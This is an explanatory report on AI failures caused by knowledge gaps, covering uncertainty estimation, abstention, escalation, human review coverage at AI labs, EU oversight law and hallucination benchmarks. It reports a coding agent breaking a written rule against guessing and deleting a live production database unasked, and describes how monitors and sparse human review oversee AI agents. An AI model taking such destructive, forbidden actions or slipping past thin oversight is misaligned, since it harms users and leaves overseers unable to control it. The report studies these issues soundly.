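# Failures from gaps in an AI model's knowledge: how much people can supervise, and what uncertainty estimation, abstention and escalation can add

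## What is a knowledge-gap failure, and what does it mean to supervise it?

AI systems now answer questions, write software and operate other computer systems, often without a person watching. Most of them run on large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text. A *knowledge-gap failure* is a wrong answer or harmful action that happens because the model lacked knowledge its task depended on and did not detect the gap, not because it pursued a goal its developer did not intend. If the result is a plausible false statement that the model presents as fact, researchers call it a *hallucination*. If the model is an *agent*, meaning that it takes actions as well as producing text, the result can be a deleted file or a damaged machine.

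People have time to check only part of such systems' work. A system could also flag cases where its estimated uncertainty is high, and then either decline to answer them or pass them to a person. How much this helps depends on how well its uncertainty estimates predict its errors.

### Mistakes and the other risks of AI

The definition builds on *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy and divides AI risk into four areas according to what drives the harm. In *misuse*, a user deliberately gets the system to do damage, for example by having it help with a cyberattack. In *misalignment*, the system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. In a *mistake*, the system causes harm without knowing that it will. *Structural risks* arise from interactions among many people, organisations and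 AI systems, where no single party is at fault. A real incident can belong to more than one area.

Their example of a mistake is an agent that runs a power grid. The agent does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line, which burns out and causes an outage. If the agent had the maintenance record and overloaded the line anyway, because its training rewarded it for the amount of power delivered, the same outage would be misalignment.

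The difference depends on the word "know", which Shah and colleagues define broadly. Harm counts as misalignment when it has *intrinsic reasons*, factors present in the model or its training process that the system could in principle predict. The model need not be able to put such a factor into words, as long as researchers could detect it in the model's internal activity. *Extrinsic reasons* lie in the surroundings. For example, a system tells a normally funny joke about death to a user who has not mentioned being at a funeral. In another case, a hospital system reads the digital records, but the staff pass on the decisive information by word of mouth.

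Under this wide meaning, some cases of ignorance count as misalignment. If a model repeats a falsehood it learned from its training data, the reason is intrinsic, although the model pursues no unwanted goal. This is still a knowledge-gap failure, so the term is somewhat broader than "mistake" in the DeepMind sense. "Knowledge-gap failure" also covers everyday wrong answers, whereas Shah and colleagues are concerned with harm on the scale of humanity, where they expect mistakes to matter less than misuse or misalignment.

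Which remedies can work depends on whether the AI system has the relevant fact. Against misalignment, Shah and colleagues propose *informed oversight*, in which overseers learn everything the system knew when it produced an output and use that to judge the output. But questioning an agent can't reveal the state of the power line if the agent never had that information. At most, overseers could find a sign that something is missing, such as the absence of a recent inspection report. However, the agent isn't concealing anything, so ordinary safety engineering applies, including measures such as a shield, a separate check that verifies each action before it takes effect.

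Real incidents are rarely so clear-cut. Jacobs's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* describes an April 2026 incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. A coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 met a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, assuming that this would affect only the test environment. The deletion erased the live database and its backups in nine seconds. This resembles the power line case, but the agent had also broken a written rule against guessing and run a destructive command that nobody had requested. Ignorance explains the extent of the damage better than it explains the decision to delete. The account of the guess is also weak evidence of what caused the action, because the agent generated it afterwards, when the founder asked for an explanation.

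### Control, oversight and escalation

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) uses "supervision" to cover both control and oversight. *Control* is operational and happens before or during an action, through a programmed limit, a required confirmation or a person who can stop the process. *Oversight* happens after the action, as in an audit of logs, or at the level of policy and governance. At PocketOS, a confirmation step on the deletion would have been control. Instead, the firm had to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. The deletion took nine seconds, which is an example of what the paper calls a speed mismatch, where harm arrives faster than a person can understand and react.

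Other writers define oversight differently. In *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025), "human oversight" in its narrower sense usually means people who watch a system while it runs. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) places the overseer outside the normal chain of decisions, able to step in without taking part in each one. Someone who approves every output without checking it takes part in every decision but does not oversee the system. Manheim and Homewood themselves allow for "active" oversight in real time, and concede that the label can depend on where one draws the system's boundary. For example, a factory line with a human inspector at the end can be described as a machine under oversight or as one larger system with a control inside it. For knowledge-gap failures, it matters in practice whether the person checks before or after the damage is done.

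In both cases somebody has to notice that something is wrong. Manheim and Homewood treat detection as the precondition of all oversight. They distinguish errors that reviewers miss through carelessness or fatigue, which a second review can catch, from errors that reviewers lack the understanding to recognize, which it can't. Reviewers are especially likely to miss knowledge-gap failures because they lack that understanding. If neither the model nor the grid supervisor has seen the maintenance log, the supervisor will approve the overload.

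Two numbers describe how much a review process can do. *Supervision coverage* is the share of a system's outputs or actions that a person examines. The *reviewer detection rate* is the share of wrong cases that a person recognises as wrong when shown them. Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying coverage, detection and remediation (the share of detected failures that somebody can still correct) as a rough measure when nothing better exists.

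A system can also take part in its own supervision. *Abstention* means the model declines to answer or act, for instance by saying it does not know. *Escalation* means a case goes to a person, or the system stops and asks one. Abstention lowers the *answered share*, the proportion of cases the model handles. Research on selective prediction, the study of models that may decline to answer, calls this share "coverage", but the term does not refer to how much people check. Escalation takes reviewers' time. Neither is automatically safe. Shah and colleagues point out that a system steering a continuous process cannot just do nothing. If an agent is driving a car at a wall, blocking the agent still leaves the car moving. A power grid has the same problem.

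### Two kinds of uncertainty

To abstain or escalate at the right moment, a system needs an *uncertainty estimate*, a number meant to measure how likely a given output is to be wrong. This uncertainty can have two sources. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from chance or ambiguity in the case itself. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, for which no further data would allow a better forecast than 50% heads. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from missing information, and more information reduces it. In an example from *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), a model that learned mostly from English text has high epistemic uncertainty in a language with few written resources, and training on more text in that language reduces it.

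The boundary depends on what information is within reach, as Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, argue. Even the coin becomes more predictable to someone who knows its exact physical state at the toss. They therefore define epistemic uncertainty as whatever part of the doubt the available means of inquiry can remove:

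reducible uncertainty = H(before) − average H(after)

Here H is Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. Suppose one power line in ten is overdue for repair. For an agent without the log, there is a 10% chance that a given line is overdue, an entropy of about 0.47 bits. If reading the log shows whether the line is overdue, H falls to zero, and all 0.47 bits were epistemic. If no log exists, the same 10% behaves like random chance.

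The same reasoning applies to vague requests. An instruction to write a post advertising a research job leaves length, tone and audience open. Earlier work classified such ambiguity as aleatoric uncertainty, which is supposedly irreducible, yet recommended reducing it by asking the user a question. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object to this contradiction. They also object to treating uncertainty only as a reason to reject an answer, when the system could ask a question or look something up. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) goes further and calls the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty too crude for language models, though useful as a foundation.

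The distinction matters for supervision, even if it is crude, because a reviewer who has the log can correct the grid agent but no reviewer can predict the coin toss. An uncertainty estimate that doesn't separate the two will send reviewers some cases in which they can do no better than the machine.

### Calibration and discrimination

Uncertainty estimates can be good in two separate ways. They have good *calibration* when stated confidence matches the actual success rate, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. They have good *discrimination* when right answers get higher confidence scores than wrong ones.

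If it rains on 30 of 100 days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. A second forecaster says 60% on 40 of the days, and it rains on 24 of them; on the other 60 days this forecaster says 10%, and it rains on 6. These forecasts are also perfectly calibrated, but they help separate rainy days from dry ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC, the usual measure of this ability to discriminate, as a bet that a randomly chosen rainy day had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen dry day. If ties count as half a win, the first forecaster wins 50% of these bets and the second about 79%. A forecaster who says 90% on every rainy day and 80% on every dry day would win them all, despite terrible calibration.

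Deciding which cases a person should see first requires only discrimination, because only the order of the cases matters. A rule such as "act alone above 95% confidence" also requires calibration, because it relies on the confidence value itself. A better-calibrated forecaster can even be less useful. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of electing a pope from 100 cardinals. Giving each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. Giving 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the others scores worse on calibration but is far more informative.

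Language models can show the same pattern. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared confidence signals from small open models on 842 questions, of which the models got about 28% right. The confidence that models stated in words had a lower average calibration error (0.037) than a score based on how often ten sampled answers agreed (0.070). Yet the agreement score was about twice as good at separating right answers from wrong ones. The verbal score looked calibrated largely because it stayed close to the average success rate, like the forecaster with the constant 30%. The largest of these models has 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the figures may not carry over to leading systems. But the arithmetic is the same for a model of any size, so a score that stays near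 the average success rate can look calibrated even if it barely separates right answers from wrong ones.

### One million decisions

Suppose a system makes 1,000,000 decisions and 1% of them, 10,000, are wrong. People have time to review 1% of the decisions, which is also 10,000, and their detection rate is 80%. The number of errors they catch is:

errors caught = all errors × share of errors that reach a reviewer × reviewer detection rate

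If reviewers pick cases at random, the share of errors they see equals the coverage, 1%. They see about 100 errors and catch 80. If they instead use an uncertainty estimate to choose the cases, and half of all errors are among them, they see 5,000 errors and catch 4,000, leaving 6,000 uncaught. Reviewers picking at random would have to examine 500,000 decisions to catch that many.

| Case (10,000 decisions reviewed) | Errors made | Errors reviewers see | Errors caught | Errors left |
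|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 decisions, 1% wrong, random review | 10,000 | 100 | 80 | 9,920 |
| Same, half of all errors in the queue | 10,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Same, every error in the queue | 10,000 | 10,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| 10,000,000 decisions, 0.1% wrong, random review | 10,000 | 10 | 8 | 9,992 |

Assuming that the estimate flags half of the errors is demanding. The queue has room for only 5,000 of the 990,000 right decisions, so the estimate must flag half of the errors but only about 0.5% of the right decisions. If the scores of right and wrong decisions followed two bell curves of equal width, that would take an AUROC of about 0.97. Even a perfect ranking would leave 2,000 errors, because reviewers miss a fifth of the errors they see. The example also keeps the detection rate at 80% when the share of errors in the queue rises from 1% to 50%, but real reviewers' detection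 rate may change. It counts an error as caught even if a reviewer sees it too late to undo it, and it gives a burnt-out power line the same weight as a misspelt name.

In the last row, the model's error rate falls to a tenth of what it was and people use it ten times as much, so it still makes 10,000 errors. If the reviewers still have time for 10,000 decisions, their coverage drops to 0.1%, and they find 8 errors by random review instead of 80. Review guided by an uncertainty estimate could still catch 4,000, but only if the estimate flags no more than 5,000 of the 9,990,000 right decisions, a standard about ten times as strict as before.

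## How much of what AI systems do is checked by people?

The worked example of a million decisions assumed that people had time to review 1% of them. Inside two of the companies that build the leading models, the public figures for dedicated human review are 0.01% or less. In other settings a person nominally sees everything, as when a chat user reads each answer or a programmer approves each action of a coding agent. Much of that coverage is now disappearing as users turn off the approval step.

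### Inside two AI companies

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects what OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed about human review of the AI agents that work inside the two firms. The paper comes from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and argues that policymakers should set a standard for such disclosures. At both firms, AI programs called monitors read the agents' sessions and flag those that look harmful, and people then read a small selection of the flagged sessions.

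Pistillo and colleagues base their estimate for OpenAI on the company's own March 2026 account of how it monitors its internal coding agents. They infer that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 coding sessions went to a person for review.

The Anthropic estimate combines two documents. According to the company's August 2026 risk report, people review on the order of 50 transcripts (records of agents' sessions) a week. The Anthropic Institute, part of the same company, has published measurements of the pace of AI development, which put the flagging rate at one to two transcripts in every thousand. The monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. Anthropic does not publish the total, but it follows from the other numbers:

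100,000 flags ÷ 2 per thousand = 50 million transcripts a week

100,000 flags ÷ 1 per thousand = 100 million transcripts a week

Fifty reviews out of 50 to 100 million transcripts is one in every one to two million. Even a flagged transcript has only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being reviewed by a person.

These numbers are rough. The review figure describes the period up to mid-July 2026 and the flagging rate comes from a later publication, so the division mixes dates. The Anthropic figures cover only the company's most-used internal platform, and OpenAI says its monitoring covers most settings. Neither estimate covers what customers do with the models. The estimates also count whole sessions, which may contain one action or several hundred.

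A larger omission is the attention that engineers pay to their own agents. Pistillo and colleagues say that people review less than 0.01% of internal agent activity. That is fair for dedicated safety review, but too low as a measure of supervision coverage, judging by other figures in the same report. Anthropic classed 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026 as led by its model, Claude, meaning that the agent does most of a task and a person supervises and approves the output. More than 90% of the work was at or above the level called "AI collaborates", where agents do large pieces under close human direction, so close direction still applied to roughly two thirds of the work. Anthropic also found that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. People are evidently looking at much of this work, though perhaps not closely, since Anthropic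 has acknowledged that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

A further problem with knowledge-gap failures is that the monitors look for misbehaviour. OpenAI describes its system as monitoring for misalignment. The main threat model in Anthropic's risk report excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes, as the blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. If an agent deletes a storage volume on a guess, as happened at PocketOS, a monitor might well flag it, but it would have little reason to flag an agent that relies in good faith on an outdated figure.

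If flags are unrelated to honest mistakes, the 50 transcripts that people read each week are no better than a random sample for finding such mistakes. Assuming that 1% of transcripts contain an honest mistake, reviewers would see one every two weeks on average, while the agents would make between 500,000 and a million every week. The share of mistakes that reviewers see would be the same at any error rate.

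Most of this review also happens after the AI has acted. Anthropic says that it almost always happens within a week of the session, and within a few days when a model is newly deployed. It is therefore oversight rather than control, because it can reveal a pattern of errors for the company to correct but usually comes too late to stop any single error.

The share of problems that reviewers catch at this stage is unknown. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who read the flagged transcripts, and Anthropic says it did not extensively evaluate that step. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting deliberate flaws in the agents' work and counting how many get past both monitors and people. US airport security already does something similar by adding images of fake weapons to screeners' X-ray feeds.

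### When a person approves every step

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked by default for permission before writing any file or running any command. Programmers who kept this setting had full control over these actions because they saw each one before it took effect, but many did not keep it.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that other firms build on Anthropic's models. According to a summary by the technology news site The Decoder, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of their sessions, and the share had passed 40% by about 750 sessions. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns against 5% for beginners. This suggests that with practice people stop approving each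 step in advance and instead watch the work and step in when something looks wrong. That is a reasonable way to supervise an agent whose errors are visible, but an agent that confidently acts on a false assumption may give the user no reason to step in.

The study also found some human involvement in 87% of the agents' actions on simple tasks, but only 67% on complex ones. "Involvement" is a loose category and may mean only that a person was present in the conversation. Still, the lower figure for complex tasks is a concern if those tasks also depend on more knowledge.

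Even where people kept the approval step, it is hard to tell how much they checked. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that approval can become a habit, but grants that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, an attentive programmer and one who always clicks "yes" will differ on only three, and telling them apart would require knowing which requests were bad as well as how many were approved.

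On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made automatic approval the default for new sessions on several of its plans. In this mode the model decides on permissions itself, and safeguards check actions before they run. Anthropic reports that automatic approval matched or outperformed manual review on every measure tested. The company has a commercial interest in that result, since business customers who adopted the mode complete about 25% more code changes. But the result is plausible if people had mostly been approving actions by reflex, in which case removing their check greatly reduces the share of actions that people review but makes the system only slightly less safe.

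Unlike the programmer, a chat user reads the whole reply, but people mostly ask questions because they don't know the answer. Someone who asks which of two medicines is safe to take with a third has no independent way to recognise a wrong reply. And if the model has read twenty web pages to write three paragraphs, the user reads the paragraphs but usually none of the pages.

### What the law requires

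Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets rules for human oversight of high-risk systems. These are mainly systems for listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and the operation of electricity supply, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices. Providers must design these systems so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons during the period in which they are in use". The oversight measures must be in proportion to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use.

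The article then requires that the overseer be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, notice anomalies and unexpected performance, and interpret the system's output correctly. The overseer must also be able to stay alert to *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Finally, the overseer must be able to disregard or reverse an output and to halt the system.

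None of this sets a minimum for supervision coverage. A grid operator with a trained engineer, a clear display and a stop button could plausibly comply even if nobody looked at most of the individual decisions. Article 14 comes close to requiring full coverage only for systems that identify people remotely by face or other bodily features. The organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The law allows an exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum when EU or national law considers the double check disproportionate.

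Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU's 2026 Digital Omnibus amendments postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even then, it would mostly not cover the agents behind the OpenAI and Anthropic figures, because general coding and research work is not on the list. Pistillo and colleagues find that existing and proposed laws largely do not require companies to disclose how much review they have handed to AI, and that companies report this voluntarily, each using its own measures.

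### Why coverage falls as use grows

The arithmetic behind falling coverage is simple:

highest possible coverage = reviewers' total time ÷ (number of outputs × time per review)

A company can get more output from AI systems by adding computers, but it gets more review time only by hiring people or having staff do less of something else. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time. By November, agents in OpenAI's research organisation put in 5.7 workdays for every human workday. If checking took a tenth of the time the agents spent on the work, OpenAI's researchers would need more than half of each workday to check everything.

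Reviewing every Anthropic transcript would be impractical. If a person needs ten minutes for each, reading 50 million a week, the lowest estimate, would take about 8.3 million hours, or some 208,000 people working 40 hours each. Reading only the 100,000 flagged transcripts would take a little over 400 people, and the 50 that people do read take one person about a day. The company could increase coverage many times by spending more on it, but people would still read only a fraction of a percent.

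Existing review teams also have little spare capacity. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags at once, which would take 100 weeks to clear at 50 reviews a week. They concede that reviewers could work faster in an emergency, though it is unclear by how much.

AI is also increasing the amount of code that people have to review. According to press accounts of Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the amount of code per engineer has risen about eightfold, and Claude writes more than 80% of the code that the company merges into its shared codebase. By November 2026 the share was above 90%. These percentages don't show how much of the code people reviewed. But with eight times as much code, an engineer who once spent an hour a day reading colleagues' code would need eight hours to read it with the same care. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the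 new bottleneck at Anthropic. The use of coding agents is also spreading outside AI companies. In a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic notes that the proportion of GitHub projects in which coding agents are active is over twice what it was in late 2025.

Competition gives companies a reason to drop human review instead of hiring more reviewers. Suppose a task takes ten hours, one of which is human review. If agents do the other nine hours' work ten times faster, the whole task takes 1.9 hours, more than half of which is review. As agents get faster still, review takes up a growing share of the total time, an effect engineers call Amdahl's law. A company that drops the review step can then finish the same task in less than half the time of a rival that keeps it.

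Some AI output doesn't need a human reader. When OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, around 10,000 of them worked for 88 hours and produced 130 billion tokens (word fragments). Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person would need 3,500 to 4,500 years of full-time reading to get through it. Nobody had to, because a computer program could verify the proof. No program can verify in the same way that a transmission line has been maintained or that a medicine is safe for a particular patient. In such work, the number of errors that take effect unchecked depends mostly on how often the models make them.

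## Do knowledge-gap failures become rarer as models become more capable?

Whether knowledge-gap failures are becoming rarer depends on the measure. A new model can get fewer of the same questions wrong than its predecessor, but still be wrong as often on the work people give it if that work has become harder. Even if both error rates fall, the total number of errors can rise because people use the models more. People often confuse these three measures when they argue about whether AI is becoming reliable.

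Shah and colleagues expect severe harm from mistakes to be much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, and they list better capabilities first among their remedies. The expectation makes sense because mistakes occur wherever a model happens to lack knowledge, with no adversary searching for weak points in the safeguards. Knowledge, testing and shields therefore all reduce mistakes. A more capable grid agent, for example, would be more likely to look for the maintenance record before raising the load.

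Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that improving capability does not automatically improve reliability, and that a weaker system can be reliable within the range of work it can do. Their examples include a New York City government chatbot that gave illegal business advice. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Shah and colleagues write about severe harm and Rabanser and colleagues about dependable everyday work. For example, a model could give wrong answers about tax law for years without causing a disaster.

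### Fewer refusals, more wrong answers

The best-known early evidence suggested that knowledge-gap failures do not become rarer. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared models from three families: OpenAI's GPT models, Meta's LLaMA and the open model BLOOM. Within each family, some models were larger than others, or their developers had trained them further to follow instructions and give answers that people like. The researchers tested the models on sums, anagrams, geography, science and rearranging information, and sorted the replies into correct, incorrect and avoidant, meaning that the model declined or evaded the question.

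The larger and more heavily trained models got more questions right, but they also avoided far fewer and gave wrong answers to many of the questions they no longer avoided. For example, with invented numbers, an older model might get 40 of 100 questions right, avoid 45 and get 15 wrong, while its successor gets 60 right, avoids 10 and gets 30 wrong. The successor is more capable but makes twice as many knowledge-gap failures. Its wrong answers are also harder to spot because they look like sensible attempts.

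Zhou and colleagues also compared the errors with people's judgements of how hard each question was. The newer models could solve some very hard problems but still failed some that people found easy, and no range of easy questions was free of error. Reviewers who skip the easy cases to save time would therefore miss some errors.

Those models date from 2023 and earlier. Their successors' results on a test that counts avoidance separately show that it does not have to disappear as capability grows.

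### Counting admissions of ignorance

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, describes a test of 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and the sciences. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. The models have no web search and are told to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

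With c correct answers, p partially correct answers, i incorrect answers and a abstentions, the three scores are:

accuracy = c ÷ (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i ÷ (p + i + a)

index = 100 × (c − i) ÷ (c + p + i + a)

The index runs from −100 to 100. A model that is right as often as it is wrong scores 0, and so does a model that abstains from every question.

A hallucination rate of 60% means that, of the questions the model failed to get fully right, it answered 60% wrongly and declined or partly answered the rest. People easily misread it as the share of all the model's answers that are false. The rate can even rise while a model improves. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines 30. Its hallucination rate is 20 ÷ 50, or 40%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline, the rate becomes 20 ÷ 30, or 67%, although its wrong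 answers are the same.

The number closest to a knowledge-gap failure rate is therefore the share of all questions that the model gets wrong, which follows from the published scores:

wrong share = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy) = accuracy − index ÷ 100

So a model can reduce its wrong answers by knowing more or by declining more often when it doesn't know.

These rates are probably much higher than an ordinary user would see, because Jackson and colleagues selected questions that leading models found hard from a set that an automated system wrote using authoritative sources. The scores are useful for comparing models, but they are little help in estimating how often a chatbot is wrong in a typical conversation.

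### The same questions, newer models

At the test's launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, led by Claude 4.1 Opus with 4.8. GPT-5 and Grok 4 were more accurate, at 39% each, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%. General ability was a poor guide to performance, since some models with strong scores on broader tests did badly here and Meta's older Llama 3.1 405B did well. Days later Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 13. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributes the gain mainly to higher accuracy, as the model's hallucination rate was 88%, the same as that of Gemini 2.5.

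The best score on the original questions then rose quickly. In the first half of 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard with 33. In June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 40 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), again mostly because it knew more. In about 8% of tasks across the firm's wider set of tests, a safety filter passed the question to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the 40 is not purely Fable 5's score. A later version of the leaderboard put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 43.

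In October 2026 the firm changed the test. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version, 1.1, has 3,000 questions. The firm dropped questions that had become too easy, along with the 600 it had published, added new ones and corrected faulty ones. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, and most models score lower on the new one. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard with a score of 54 before the November releases of Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2.

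The table lists some of these results. The starred figures are calculated from the published ones using the formulas above, so they may be off by about a point.

| Model | Version of the test | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Index | Wrong share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | original | 39% | 81% | −10* | 49%* |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | original | 36% | 48% | 4.8 | 31%* |
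| Gemini 3 Pro | original | 53% | 88% | 13 | 40%* |
| GPT-5.5 | original | 57% | 86%* | 20 | 37%* |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | original | 67% | 73%* | 43 | 24%* |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 69%* | 46 | 22%* |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59%* | 11% | 54 | 5%* |

Knowledge-gap failures have become much rarer on fixed questions. Claude Fable 5.1 gets about half as many of the original questions wrong as GPT-5 did. Most of that improvement comes from knowing more, because the share of questions not answered correctly fell from 61% for GPT-5 to 33% for Claude Fable 5.1. The hallucination rate fell only a little, and Claude Fable 5.1 still guesses about seven times in ten when it lacks a fact.

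Google's models improved mainly by declining to answer more often. Gemini 4 Carbon knows only slightly more than Gemini 3 Pro did, but its hallucination rate is 11% instead of 88%, and its wrong answers fell from about 40% of questions to about 5%. The questions changed between the two tests, which may explain part of the gap, but most models did worse on the new set, so the change probably makes the improvement look smaller than it was. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro fitted the 2024 pattern, in which the models that knew most almost never declined to answer. Gemini 4 Carbon does not fit it, so the pattern owed more to how developers trained their models than to capability.

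Declining has a downside. Gemini 4 Carbon leaves about 37% of the questions unanswered or only partly answered, against 10% for Claude Fable 5.1. Which model is preferable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, Carbon scores higher, 54 to 46, which is the published result. If a wrong answer does only a third as much harm, Fable scores higher, about 61 to 57. If it does three times as much, Carbon scores higher, about 45 to 2.

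Abstention alone is also weak evidence that a model is more capable. On the later leaderboard for the original questions, the tiny model MiniCPM5-1B has the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. On version 1.1, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, but Carbon scores higher overall.

The newest OpenAI models still often guess when they don't know the answer. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, although Astra is second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy. If Astra's accuracy is close to the 68% of Claude Fable 5.1, it answers roughly 19% of the questions wrong, which is 59% of the remaining 32%. On a test of questions about software, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points below its predecessor because it more often left out key facts. These omissions aren't false statements,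 but a programmer who relies on the answer may end up with the same gap in knowledge.

### Harder questions and longer tasks

Few people use leading models to answer quiz questions without web access. *HalluHard* (February 2026) put 950 opening questions on legal cases, scientific research, medical guidelines and programming to leading models and continued each one as a conversation. The models had to cite a source for their factual claims, and an automated judge looked up the sources to check whether they supported the claims. Claude Opus 4.5 with web search did best, but its hallucination rate was still about 30%. Without search, its rate was roughly twice as high.

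Search removed about half of the problem. It is good at stopping a model from inventing a court case, because the model can find real ones, but models still misstated the content of real sources at high rates. A lawyer who checks only that the cited judgment exists would miss these errors. Opus 4.5 is now a year old, and the newest models would presumably do better, though people may also ask them harder questions.

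The same thing happens whenever a test is made harder as models improve. After Artificial Analysis replaced the easy questions, most scores fell, which the firm attributes to the new questions rather than to worse models. Someone who follows only the latest version of each test could conclude that error rates have barely changed in years, even if every model does better than its predecessor on every question.

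People similarly give models harder tasks as the models improve. A user who trusted a 2024 model to draft an email may ask a 2026 model to prepare a tax return. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested six models on tasks from the organisation's own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two that top Epoch's index of general capabilities. Some of these shortfalls were probably in judgement or style rather than knowledge, but they show that a model can lead on standard tests and still fall short on work that people would like to hand over.

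Length alone can cancel out an improvement. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, each with a 1% chance of an error that it won't notice. If the errors are independent, it gets through the whole task without one with probability:

0.99^100 ≈ 37%

A model that errs on 1% of steps has about a 37% chance of completing a 100-step task without error (0.99^100). If a better model errs on only 0.1% of steps but people now give it 1,000-step tasks, its chance is about the same (0.999^1000), and users see tasks go wrong as often as before. Real agents catch and repair some of their own errors, so this calculation overstates how often tasks fail, but longer tasks still counteract the lower error rate per step.

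### Fifteen agents, five runs each

Rabanser and colleagues tested this wider kind of reliability in agents. They compared 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 assistant tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. In τ-bench, an agent helps simulated airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

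Each agent did each task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, and changed the format of the data the tools returned. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was. They then calculated twelve measures along four dimensions: *consistency* (whether the agent behaves the same way each time), *robustness* (whether it copes with changed conditions), *predictability* (whether its confidence matches its success) and *safety* (how often and how badly it breaks rules).

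The measure of consistent outcomes depends on p, the share of the five runs that succeed:

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent scores 1 if it succeeds in all five attempts or fails in all five. Four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Every model scored low, including the leading ones, so agents often failed tasks they had shown they could do. An agent with an 80% chance of success on each attempt will almost certainly succeed at least once in five tries, but has only a 33% chance of succeeding all five times (0.8^5).

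When an agent succeeds at a task on some runs and fails on others, the failures are not quite knowledge gaps in the ordinary sense, because the agent evidently had what it needed on some runs. But they make it less likely that people could learn which tasks an agent can handle and leave it unsupervised on those. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to solve a problem.

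In the robustness tests, most agents coped well with broken tools and changed data formats, but many still did worse when a request was reworded. The latest models showed modest improvements.

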